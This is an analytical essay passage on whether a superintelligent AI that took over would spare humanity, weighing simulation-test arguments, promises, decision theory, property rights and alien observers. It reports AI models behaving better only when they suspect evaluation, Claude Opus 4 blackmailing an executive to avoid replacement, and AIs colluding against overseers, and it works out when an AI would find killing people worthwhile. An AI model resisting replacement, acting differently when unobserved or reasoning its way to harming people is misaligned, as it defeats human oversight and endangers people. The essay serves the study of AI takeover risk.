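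Readers of *AI Needs Us?* disagreed about whether simulations would make living humans unnecessary. One thought that an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations and could then do without them. The author doubted that calibration could ever succeed. The reader replied that even if a simulation were possible, the AI would need the original to check it against.

Some of that checking could be quick. A successor would need about 3,000 correct predictions in a row to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below one in a thousand, by the same calculation as for common-cause failures. If it made one independent prediction a day about each of a thousand people, that would take three days.

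Other checks would take as long as a human life or longer. A successor could not find out in three days whether it had correctly predicted how a childhood illness affects people at 70, or how a new religion changes over a century. It could test its simulation by predicting known history from earlier records, but that would not show whether the simulation worked in conditions people had never faced. If it cared about such questions, it would have a reason to keep some people for decades or centuries, but not for billions of years.

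The simulations would still be useful even though chaos would soon make a simulated society diverge from the real one, as a long-range forecast diverges from the weather. A successor interested in how societies generally behave could run the simulation thousands of times and study the range of outcomes, whereas living people would give it only one. *AI Needs Us?* also raises the moral objection that ending a simulation detailed enough to contain conscious people would kill them, but this would deter only a successor that already cared about such beings.

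Irreducibility could still favour living people if it made simulation energy-intensive. Without a shortcut, an accurate simulation would have to go through every step that mattered in a real brain. A brain runs on about thirty watts, by Schmidhuber's figure, although keeping its owner alive takes much more. If the successor's computers needed more energy to do the same work than it takes to keep a person alive, studying living people would be the most energy-efficient way to find out what people would do. They would lose that advantage once the successor built more efficient computers, or found that a cruder simulation answered its questions well enough.

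## Could a successor ever be sure that nobody is testing it?

A successor that could simulate people might wonder whether somebody was simulating it too. If its world were a test, its treatment of the humans there could determine what happened to it afterwards, so it might spare them even if it had no use for their labour, advice or knowledge. That reason would last only while the successor thought a test likely enough to affect its decision.

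### From a threat to an offer

Rolf Nelson made an early promise of this kind on an online message board in 2007. Turchin quotes Nelson's promise that if people created a friendly AI before a rogue one, the friendly AI would copy the rogue that might have existed instead and put the copy in a simulated world. If the copy destroyed humanity there, the friendly AI would switch it off. A real rogue that knew of the promise could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it would have a reason to leave people alone. Nelson claimed only a low chance of success.

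Nelson also promised that once the friendly AI existed, he would ask it which promise he should have made in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one. Turchin notes that a rogue AI could doubt that anyone would ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to it, or that it could model the rogue accurately.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses the idea, calling it *anthropic capture*. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward.

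Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a version of the idea against Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. Soares argued that people with today's technology could not build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence. He also argued that they could not get an AI to hand over half the universe by promising its simulated copies a share of that half, because the AI would do better to keep everything. Threatening to torture the copies would also fail, he argued, if a smart AI refused to give in to threats, which it might do to avoid attracting more of them.

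Matolcsi largely accepts these points and designs his proposal around them. In it, the simulators live in the far future, ask for one planet rather than half the universe, and offer a reward.

### What Matolcsi proposes

The simulators are descendants of a civilisation like ours that built a superintelligence that shared its goals, and then settled a large part of the universe. They spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating societies that are about to build human-level AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over its world. If computer simulations were not good enough, the simulators could use real planets with fake stars, and watch through tiny robots as life evolved and built AI.

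In some of these worlds an AI takes over. To pass the test, it has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then alter its own code so that it will never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may interfere only as much as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out. It can take as long as it needs to work out how to make this commitment reliable.

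The AI must commit before it becomes much more intelligent or better informed, and before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. It would break this rule if it first built a successor clever enough to detect the simulation, began colonising space on a large scale, or ran computations meant to strain the simulators' computers.

If the AI passes, the simulators check that its commitment is sound, reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe to use as it likes, within some limits such as a ban on torture. If it harms people or starts testing its world first, they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.

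The simulators offer ten planets for one to make up for the possibility that the AI is in *base reality*, the physical world, where sparing humanity means giving up the Earth and getting nothing back. Matolcsi says that ten is a made-up number and that the simulators could choose a better one. He would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free.

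### When sparing Earth pays

Let $p$ be the probability that the successor is in such a test, and suppose for now that the only alternative is base reality. Suppose also that it values every real planet equally. If it spares humanity, it gains ten planets in the test and loses one in base reality, so it expects to gain

$$10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1.$$

Sparing Earth therefore pays as long as $p > 1/11$, or about 9 per cent. With a reward of $R$ planets, the threshold is $1/(R+1)$. It is simpler to put this in terms of odds, because evidence multiplies them:

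$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{R}.$$

Suppose the successor starts at even odds that it is in a test, then finds several independent pieces of evidence that each halve those odds.

| Pieces of evidence | Odds of a test | Expected gain from sparing Earth, 10-planet reward | Expected gain, 1,000-planet reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 4.5 planets | 499.5 planets |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 0.22 | 110 |
| 4 | 1 to 16 | −0.35 | 58 |
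| 9 | 1 to 512 | −0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | −0.99 | −0.02 |

If the reward is ten planets, the successor's reason to preserve humanity ends with the fourth piece of evidence that nobody is testing it. With a reward of 1,000 planets, the reason lasts until the tenth piece, and with a million planets, until the twentieth. A larger reward therefore extends the reason only logarithmically, as lower upkeep did when the successor was searching for a use for humans.

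The reason to keep a few people would last longer than the reason to keep everyone. If a small free population used a thousandth of the planet, the two-planet reward would be worth pursuing until the odds of being tested fell below 1 in 2,000, which would take eleven pieces of evidence against a test. Sparing everyone else would bring at most eight more planets and use nearly all of the Earth, so it would stop being worthwhile after four pieces of evidence.

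Matolcsi thinks the simulators could strike a better bargain with an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task. They would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human goals. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, 25 per cent at most. Suppose that sparing Earth would lower the AI's chance of surviving in base reality by one in a million. Sparing Earth would still improve its overall chance of survival unless the odds of a test fell below 1 in 250,000. Starting from even odds, it would take about eighteen pieces of evidence, each halving the odds, to reach that point.

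### Why it has to commit before it knows

A successor would prefer to find out whether it was in a test before deciding. At even odds, committing immediately to spare humanity is worth 4.5 planets on average. If it could look first without penalty, it would spare humanity only in the test and expect to gain 5. But then the offer would protect only simulated people, because in base reality the successor would see that nobody was testing it and take the Earth.

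The ban on looking removes this option. An AI that looks first loses the ten planets if it is in a test. If it is not, it keeps only the Earth, which it would have had anyway, so looking is worth no more than killing everyone immediately. As in the off-switch game, information would never hurt the AI if there were no penalty for getting it, but Matolcsi's ban penalizes the AI for looking.

The AI still learns things without looking for them. If the takeover lasts long enough for four pieces of evidence to turn up, the AI may no longer have a reason to commit itself. Once it has committed itself, the probability of a test no longer matters, as long as the commitment holds. The simulation argument therefore has to work only for a short time, while the AI is deciding whether to commit itself.

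### Would the doubt fade?

A successor could never be completely certain that nobody was testing it, but it wouldn't need complete certainty to stop sparing humanity. If the reward for sparing humanity were ten planets, it would stop once it was a little under 91 per cent confident that nobody was testing it.

Matolcsi expects a successor to grow more confident that nobody is testing it as it expands. A successor that had settled thousands of star systems would find it increasingly implausible that anyone would simulate so much just to see how it treated one planet. But the simulators might not have to simulate it all. They could feed false readings to the successor's telescopes and probes, and a successor that had never seen base reality would not know how much detail to expect. The simulators' universe might also have different physics and far more computing power, in which case thousands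 of star systems might be easy to simulate.

The simulators' failure to appear would also be evidence against a test, because a test has to end before anyone can give the reward. Suppose the successor spares people without committing itself, and believes that a test would have a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. Each year in which no test ends then multiplies the odds of a test by 0.99. If the odds start even, the ten-planet reward would stop being enough after about 230 years, and the 1,000-planet reward after about 690. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent, these times would shrink to about four and ten years.

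Tampering with the successor's mind could stop the doubt from fading. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could make an AI miscalculate humanity's chances of success, so that an AI in base reality could not trust the same calculation. They might also give it false memories of a thousand quiet years. Let $t$ be the chance that simulators running a test would reproduce everything an AI in base reality would see and remember. However much evidence the successor collects, it should then believe that

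$$\text{odds of a test now} \geq t \times \text{odds at the start}.$$

If the successor started at even odds and $t$ was above a tenth, the ten-planet reward would be enough indefinitely. With a 1,000-planet reward, $t would only have to be above a thousandth. The simulation argument offers its strongest lasting protection in this case, because the successor's reason to preserve humanity would survive any discovery that didn't change its view of what simulators would do.

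That view could well change. Matolcsi himself is not sure it would be ethical to tamper with the AI's mind, and simulators who cared enough about humans to run these tests might have similar scruples. The argument is also somewhat unstable, because a successor that suspected someone of altering its reasoning would have to distrust all of it, including the reasoning that led it to expect a reward.

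Matolcsi wants every being the simulators create to end up glad to have existed, so he would not let them create an AI that was always miserable. An AI that was always miserable could therefore also conclude that it was not in one of his tests and was free to kill everyone. He thinks such an AI is unlikely but accepts that his proposal could do nothing about it.

Matolcsi would also prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious, or to be actors from outside who had agreed to take part. An AI presumably could not tell whether they were, but a successor might eventually develop a reliable test for consciousness and find that billions of people around it were really suffering. That would be evidence that kind simulators were not running its world, though not proof, because Matolcsi allows for conscious people as long as they have an afterlife that makes up for their suffering.

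### How often would humanity have to succeed?

Nobody will run these tests unless some civilisation like ours builds a safe superintelligence. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of such civilisations succeed and AIs take over the rest. If each successful civilisation runs $N$ tests in which an AI takes over, there are $sN/(1-s)$ simulated takeovers for every real one. Using that ratio as the successor's odds, sparing Earth pays when

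$$N \times R > \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The left-hand side is the number of planets that each successful civilisation must be prepared to give away, and the right-hand side is the number of failed civilisations for each successful one. The simulators have to offer more than one planet for every Earth they want to save. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, a hundred tests with a reward of ten planets each are just enough, and so is a single test with a reward of 1,000. Matolcsi agrees that only the total number of planets matters to an AI that maximises its expected gain, but he prefers many tests because other kinds of AI may respond mainly to whether they are probably in a simulation.

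Soares doubts that the successful civilisations would have the resources to do it. His argument uses an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which chance events split the world into branches. If humanity is 75 coin-toss coincidences away from success, only one branch in $2^{75}$, or about $4 \times 10^{22}$, succeeds. The survivors would then struggle to secure a single star for the branches that failed, even if they gave up everything they had. Soares thinks this is compatible with giving humanity a 20 per cent chance of success, because the outcome may already be practically settled and the 20 per cent may only reflect ignorance of which way.

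The objection depends heavily on the fraction of branches that succeeded. If it were one in a billion, the survivors would have to offer about a billion planets, and on Soares's figures they would have tens of trillions of stars for each of those planets. This leaves out anything the AI would lose by delaying its expansion, which could considerably increase what the survivors would have to offer.

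Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that start from today. The simulators could come from a civilisation that branched off from ours 200 years ago, as long as its people would make a similar offer. Soares answers that more distantly related civilisations would have many more doomed ones to rescue. They might be willing to help, but we could not expect them to give us priority.

In the discussion under his post, Matolcsi and another participant turned the argument against Soares's own work. Chance events affect whether a particular researcher is born and whether he loses a week to illness. If 75 such events could not change the outcome, no researcher's efforts could do much either, and Soares might do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares replied that he had meant the figure for people in their last moments, with the AI's factories already bearing down on them, and not for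 humanity today. He thought 75 coincidences starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough to change the outcome, but his best guess was that if Earth was doomed, more than 75 would be needed from now. This makes his objection much weaker, because the simulators could easily have split off from us before now.

A successor would not know the answer either. Suppose it considers two possibilities: that tests vastly outnumber real takeovers, or that humanity practically never succeeds and there are no tests. With a ten-planet reward, it should take the Earth only if it is more than 10/11 sure of the second. (Some theories of probability would make it harder to convince, because they favour possibilities that contain more AIs in its position.)

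A successor might become sure that nobody is testing it by studying how humanity lost control. If our failure had deep causes that every similar civilisation would share, the successor could dismiss the idea of a test without examining the stars. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could guard against this by making some of their simulated civilisations less competent than the real ones. An AI among very disorganised humans could then not assume that humans were just as disorganised everywhere.

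### Whether the simulators would pay

Soares suspects that even a successful civilisation would decide against giving planets to AIs that spare distant Earths, because it could use those planets to create good lives itself. Matolcsi replies that many people would happily trade a few planets to save one full of people, and that a small minority could fund the tests.

Matolcsi promises to contribute himself if he lives to see such a future, and publishes the promise so that AIs will find it. One reader objected that nobody can bind his future self this way. A child might swear to spend any future fortune on comic books, but the adult would ignore the oath. Matolcsi admits that he could be tempted to break his promise. Today he is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, but a million years after the danger has passed, he might have no personal stake in the bargain and think the ten planets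 wasted. So he wants to make the promise now, and he expects to keep it.

The simulators' reason to reward the successor could therefore expire before the successor's reason to spare people. Another reader thought this would not matter much, because a young AI that could not tell whether humans would keep their word might put the chance at 50% and still accept the offer. If it also thought a test was as likely as not, its expected reward would be 2.5 planets and its expected loss half a planet. However, if only one successful civilisation in a hundred ran the tests, each of those would have to offer a hundred times as many planets.

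### What other simulators might want

The 1/11 threshold assumes that the successor is either in base reality or in a test run by people who want it to spare humans. Soares asks why simulators should want that, since they might equally reward an AI for achieving its own goals efficiently or for building giant gold obelisks.

Simulators who do not care how the AI treats humans make no difference to the decision. Let $h$ be the probability of a test that rewards sparing people, $r$ the probability of base reality, and $x$ the probability of a test that pays just as much for killing them. Sparing people pays when

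$$hR > r + xR.$$

Indifferent simulators do not appear in the formula because the successor gets the same from them whether or not it spares humanity. Suppose it puts the chance of a friendly test at 5 per cent, base reality at 5 per cent and indifferent simulators at 90 per cent. That 5 per cent chance of a friendly test is well below 1/11, but with a ten-planet reward the successor still expects to gain 0.45 planets by sparing humanity. Simulators who wanted people dead and offered the same reward would cancel this gain if their probability reached 4.5 per cent, almost as high as that of a friendly test.

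The crux is therefore whether friendly simulators are more likely than hostile ones. Matolcsi argues that the descendants of Earth are the most obvious candidates to simulate an Earth on the brink of an AI takeover. Some of these might be AIs that don't care about humanity, but he thinks people's descendants would have at least as good a reason to run the simulation. This is plausible, though a successor might think of candidates that people have not.

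A victorious AI could also be a hostile simulator. One reader proposed that it could use a little compute to simulate so many young AIs that a young AI would expect to be in one of those simulations and feel free to do as it liked. Matolcsi replied that running the simulations would take relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to offer more than humans who were willing to give up far more than one planet for an Earth. In the simplest case, its offer would also give the young AI no incentive. An AI that wanted only paperclips would fill its spare planets with paperclips whether or not it had promised them to a copy of itself, so the promise would not lead to any more paperclips. The promise could still influence an AI that cared about its own share and not about the total.

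Soares pointed out that humanity might also have to compete with offers from other AIs. An AI that had destroyed its makers in another branch might offer the successor two planets' worth of paperclips in return for one planet's worth of staples. The successor has only one Earth, so sparing humanity would have to be the best use of it on offer. The better-means argument therefore applies here too, with other bargains rather than machines as the alternative.

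### An AI that ignores the idea

A successor may not find any of this persuasive. Matolcsi imagines it refusing to give up a real planet for hypothetical simulators. He guesses that an AI with that attitude would not be clever enough to take over the world, but he also points out that some very shrewd politicians would never take a simulation argument seriously, which seems to undermine his guess.

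A more careful AI might have a policy of ignoring small chances of enormous rewards, because otherwise anyone could manipulate it by inventing a large enough reward. Turchin answers that the chance of being in a simulation is not small. An AI that accepted Bostrom's reasoning might put it above 50 per cent, or even above 99. But that reasoning concerns simulations in general, whereas the successor has to estimate the chance that it is in a simulation that rewards it for sparing people. Under its policy, it might well ignore a 1 in 500,000 chance of a million planets, even though sparing Earth would leave it better off on average. So very large rewards may not extend its reason to spare people as far as the arithmetic suggests.

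An early critic of Nelson's promise thought an AI would go further and alter itself, before it looked at the world, so that it could not understand such threats. The simulators would then gain nothing by making them. But this is a gamble for the AI. Suppose it wants to finish one long calculation, with a 99 per cent chance of success if it turns the Earth into computers and a 98 per cent chance if it spares people, and that the simulators let it finish only if it spares people. An AI that could not understand the threat would turn the Earth into computers, so it could succeed only in base reality. It should therefore alter itself only if it is already about 99 per cent sure that it is in base reality.

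Some AIs might understand the offer but gain nothing from it. A successor might want to do something so cruel with its ten planets that the simulators would refuse to hand them over. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute. For example, he would offer an AI that loved hunting foxes thirty planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that could not suffer. He accepts that some AIs would reject every tolerable bargain, and the offer would give those AIs no reason to spare anyone.

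### How AI models behave when they suspect a test

Researchers have begun to study whether AI models notice when someone is testing them and whether they then behave differently. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* with OpenAI. The researchers trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the training cut the o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

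The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that covert actions became less common when models had this awareness and more common when they lacked it. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models noticing the tests.

Nelson and Matolcsi both assume that an AI will treat people better if it thinks someone may be testing it, and this result supports that assumption for at least some models. It also illustrates how this reason to treat people well can expire, since the models behaved worse when they did not suspect a test.

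Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found a larger difference. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the cases in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being evaluated. This is weaker evidence than the Apollo experiment because the researchers sorted the cases by what the model said, so something else about its reasoning might explain both the conclusion and the blackmail.

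Models can also tell tests from ordinary use fairly well. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one random test and one random real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models may do better.

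These studies don't establish that a successor would see through Matolcsi's tests. People wrote the evaluations in the studies, often with artificial details that revealed they were tests, and the models had seen plenty of similar material in training. Matolcsi's simulators would be far more capable than the AI they were testing, and could rehearse the test on copies of that AI until the copies stopped noticing it.

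The models' tendency to behave better when they suspect a test may not carry over to a successor either. Developers train models to do well in situations that resemble tests, so a model might behave better in them out of habit, without weighing any reward. A successor that had lost that habit would spare people only if it worked out, before it took the Earth, that a test was likely enough and the reward for passing large enough to justify sparing them.

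## Do promises, precedents and possible equals give longer-lasting reasons?

An AI successor could have reasons to spare humanity even if it had no practical use for humans. It may have made promises to people before it took over. Afterwards it might have to deal with rival AIs, machines it builds itself, or aliens, and these agents, like simulators, might care how it treats people.

### Promises to people who can still hit back

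Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a deal with an AI that people could still shut down. People let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future they would like. An AI with a sense of honour might keep the promise because it had made it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think human honour is a quirk of evolution that an AI is unlikely to share. Without a sense of honour, the AI would need a practical reason to keep its promise.

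Game theorists usually study such reasons with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Informing shortens a prisoner's own sentence by a year whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both inform.

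Repetition can make silence worthwhile. Let $T$ be the payoff for betraying a partner who cooperates, $R$ the payoff when both cooperate and $P$ the payoff when both betray, which here are −1, −2 and −3. Let $\delta$ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Against a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and never again, cooperation pays if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \geq T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad \delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

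With these payoffs, an AI should keep its promise as long as there is at least an even chance that people will be able to respond next time.

The threshold rises as the AI becomes less dependent on people. If mutual betrayal meant only 2.5 years for the AI instead of three, the chance of another round would have to be at least two in three. At 2.1 years it would have to be at least 91 per cent, and at two years only certainty would be enough, because the AI would do as well without people's cooperation as with it. A successor already decides what happens on Earth, so it would reach that point soon after taking over, unless it still needed labour that people could withhold.

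Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a betrayal in the tenth round. Both players can foresee this, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a party who becomes strong enough can tell that the game is over. They give the example of European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

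That example is less clear-cut than it looks. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that expelling the Cherokees seriously harmed the United States, because other tribes then found its offers harder to believe and the wars against them became worse. A successor that betrayed one country early in its takeover might likewise find the rest harder to deal with, but this would deter it only while some humans could still resist.

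### Programs that can read each other

A promise could also matter before the takeover. If people would release only an AI that was going to keep its word, an AI that wanted to be released would have a reason to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares think this fails because people cannot tell which AIs will keep their word. They compare the problem to buying a used car for \$8,000 when a working car is worth \$10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying is worthwhile if more than 80 per cent of the cars on offer work. But sellers who can see that a buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones.

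The same difficulty would arise even if both sides badly wanted a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory that knows a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's own AI too. An honest bargain would save them both. However, the laboratory cannot distinguish a real commitment from a lie, or from a sincere mistake by an AI that does not know how it will think when it is smarter. The resulting superintelligence might conclude that the laboratory would have released it whether or not it was going to keep its promise, so keeping the promise would gain it nothing.

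Agents that could read each other's minds would not have this problem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that play the game once, with access to each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements.

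Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that a proof of $\varphi$ exists. If such a proof existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make $\varphi$ true. This follows from the programs' code, so the logical system can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ can also prove $\varphi$. The proof therefore exists, and the FairBots find it and cooperate.

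FairBots can do this even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. They also don't need unlimited time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate if each gives up after searching all proofs of a certain length, provided that length is large enough.

People can't take part in such a deal. They have no source code to hand over, and they can't work out what an AI's code implies about the superintelligence it will become. A young AI might also be unable to bind its later self. A successor might learn to predict people very well, but people still couldn't predict the successor, so their decisions wouldn't depend on what it was actually going to do.

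Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which is less generous than FairBot. It cooperates with itself and FairBot but betrays a program that cooperates with everyone. They defend the betrayal by comparing such a program to a cold virus that happens not to make its host seriously ill. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it to friends. Similarly, a successor that reasoned like PrudentBot would have no reason to reward the trust of people who released it without being able to check its intentions.

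The theorem does not show that real AIs will trust one another. Barasz and colleagues stress that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and Guive points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. But AIs seem more likely than people to overcome these obstacles. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns that mutually transparent AIs could use that transparency to collude against the people they work for.

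### Sparing one's makers as an example

Miller and colleagues suggest in their appeal that a successor might also spare its makers in the hope that the machines it makes will spare it. Because nothing travels faster than light, a successor spread over many star systems could not fully control its distant parts, and some of these might develop their own goals and endanger it. It would then benefit from a custom that creations do not destroy their creators.

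It is hard to see how sparing people would make such a custom more likely. A later machine could look up what the successor did, but knowing about an act of mercy would not give it a reason to do the same. At most, the record might be evidence that the successor could live beside weaker beings without harming them, and so was safe to keep. That would help the successor only if the later machine was deciding whether to treat it as a threat.

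A shared rule would be a stronger link. A society of AIs might agree to punish any member that destroyed its makers. This could work while the enforcers were stronger than the newest machine, but a machine that overtook all of them could break the rule, just as the successor could break human laws after overtaking humanity.

The choices might also be linked because the successor and its replacements reason alike. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its action will cause, so a successor that followed this theory would ignore the link. Under *functional decision theory*, an agent should choose as though it were deciding for every agent that uses the same procedure. If its replacements used the same procedure, a successor that chose to spare its makers would in effect be making that choice for its replacements too. Barasz and colleagues quote an old version of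 this idea, in which two good students given the same arithmetic problem must arrive at the same answer.

But the successor and its replacement might face different decisions, since the successor would be deciding whether to spare slow biological beings, and its replacement whether to spare a powerful machine. Both could follow the rule "spare your makers while they are useful", or "spare your makers if they are AIs", without sparing humanity.

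Even if the link holds, the successor has to expect a replacement. Let $r$ be the chance that something will one day have it at its mercy, $k$ the amount by which sparing humans raises its own chance of being spared, and $V$ what being spared is worth to it. If sparing humans costs $c$, the example is worth setting when

$$r\,k\,V > c.$$

With $V = 1{,}000$, $c = 5$ and $k = 0.02$, a successor that gave itself a 50 per cent chance of being overtaken would expect to gain 10 from setting the example, twice $c$. Once that chance fell below 25 per cent, it would expect a net loss.

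The reason therefore ends with the last successor that expects to be replaced. If that successor knows its replacement will be the last, it may lose the reason too, because its replacement will have nobody to set an example for. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier successor, as in the ten-round game. The first successor keeps the reason only if each successor thinks that its own replacement might also be replaced.

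Distance could keep that possibility open for as long as a successor keeps settling new star systems. But setting an example is a very indirect way to stay safe. Building machines that reliably valued the successor, or that never outgrew its control, would protect it better. If it could do this before it began to spread, its reason to preserve humanity as a precedent might expire quite early.

### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

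In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future machines share human values and more about whether they share human laws. He compared planning for the distant future to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, but they can live comfortably on their savings if the locals respect property. He thought people could have a long and prosperous future if machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans.

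Guive argues that if a group of AIs seized everything humans owned, each AI would fear being next, which would discourage all of them from working and investing. He compares this to Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about \$1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to let them expropriate that property, and Alaska could not stop them. Guive thinks the main reason they hold back is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

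This would protect people for longer than their usefulness as trading partners would. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are now in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disabling or destroying the other. They would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides could make many small trades and gain more from peace. Guive notes that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. His own argument is meant to hold even after human labour is worthless and people live entirely on what they own.

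We can estimate how much fear would be enough. Suppose that people own a share $h$ of all wealth, and that the AIs could seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth would then grow by a factor of $1/(1-h)$. If each also believed that the theft would lead, with probability $q$, to its losing everything, it would expect to gain only if

$$\frac{1-q}{1-h} > 1, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q < h.$$

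If people owned 90 per cent of all wealth, the AIs would gain on average by seizing it unless each thought it had at least a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. If people owned 1 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would deter them. Human property would therefore be most tempting early on, when people owned most of the world, and safer once AIs had created much more wealth. Theft would be even less attractive if it damaged the economy. If people owned half of all wealth and seizing it destroyed half of the total, the AIs would gain nothing even if they did not fear one another.

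The danger is that $q$ could fall faster than $h$. Guive names three systems of property rights that could replace the present one: rights for a single superintelligence, for agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or for AIs only. He considers a sudden takeover by a single AI unlikely, and puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. He last revised the essay in January 2026, before Anthropic published its figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Those figures don't show whether progress could become explosive without more chips, however. If a single AI did take control, it would have no rivals to reassure, so this reason would never apply.

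If there are several AIs, the main question is whether taking property from humans would make the AIs distrust one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not, just as people don't call a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hen. Guive compares humans to an ice-cream seller on a beach, whom Amazon does not rob even though it is far better organised. But Amazon and the seller are subject to the same courts, which Amazon cannot abolish, whereas a society of successors could change its laws to exclude people.

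Guive's historical evidence also suggests that a shared legal system is the main protection against seizure. He says that most conquerors, including the Mongols and the British in India, left the conquered some property. His clearest example of a profitable total seizure is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the colonists and the inhabitants shared no legal system and, he says, there were no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that people would be safer if many kinds of AI joined the existing economy gradually than if people met a separate and much stronger society of AIs all at once.

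Even AIs that began under human law could stop needing it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to inspect one another's minds, or to build an AI they all trust and gradually hand it power. Guive calls such an AI a *treaty bot* and doubts that it would remove every problem, because one party could hide a back door in it. If he is right, respecting human property might remain a useful public test of good faith for a long time. That would end once AIs could check a treaty bot for back doors, or once a rule protecting only AIs had lasted long enough for them to rely on it.

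Property law would also protect owners rather than humanity as a whole. People with no property could starve without anyone breaking the law, and owners could lawfully sell all their land to machines.

### Judges from other stars

A successor with no equals on Earth might still meet some later. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) models *grabby* civilisations, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. Such civilisations would explain why humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe. They would eventually fill it, so a species like ours would have to appear before then. On this model, a successor could expect to meet others, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years.

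An alien civilisation deciding whether to trade with the successor or fight it might look at how the successor had treated its makers. Humans who were still alive and free would be evidence that it could restrain itself and tolerate weaker beings. Two AIs that could safely read each other's minds would not need such evidence, but the successor might be afraid to let a stranger read its mind, since the stranger could be more advanced and might exploit what it found. Showing the stranger that humans were still alive and free would avoid that risk.

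This may be the longest-lasting of the reasons that depend on other agents, because the successor could not settle on Earth whether alien civilisations exist, and looking at the sky would not easily settle it either. A survey of infrared data found no obvious galaxies dominated by the waste heat of a vast civilisation. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that this does not rule out machines that expand quietly, and that searches for alien objects nearer home remain underdeveloped. The successor could search the Moon and the rest of the solar system thoroughly and become more confident that nobody was watching from close by, but it would learn much less about who might arrive later.

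A successor might not have to keep people alive throughout a long wait for aliens. If a civilisation set out from 100 million light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, light from its departure would reach Earth about a million years before the civilisation did. A slower expansion would give more warning. A successor with good records could use that time to rebuild humanity, or to fabricate evidence that people had never been in danger. It would need the original population only if the aliens could tell the difference, as Miller and colleagues suggest they might, or if they approached without warning.

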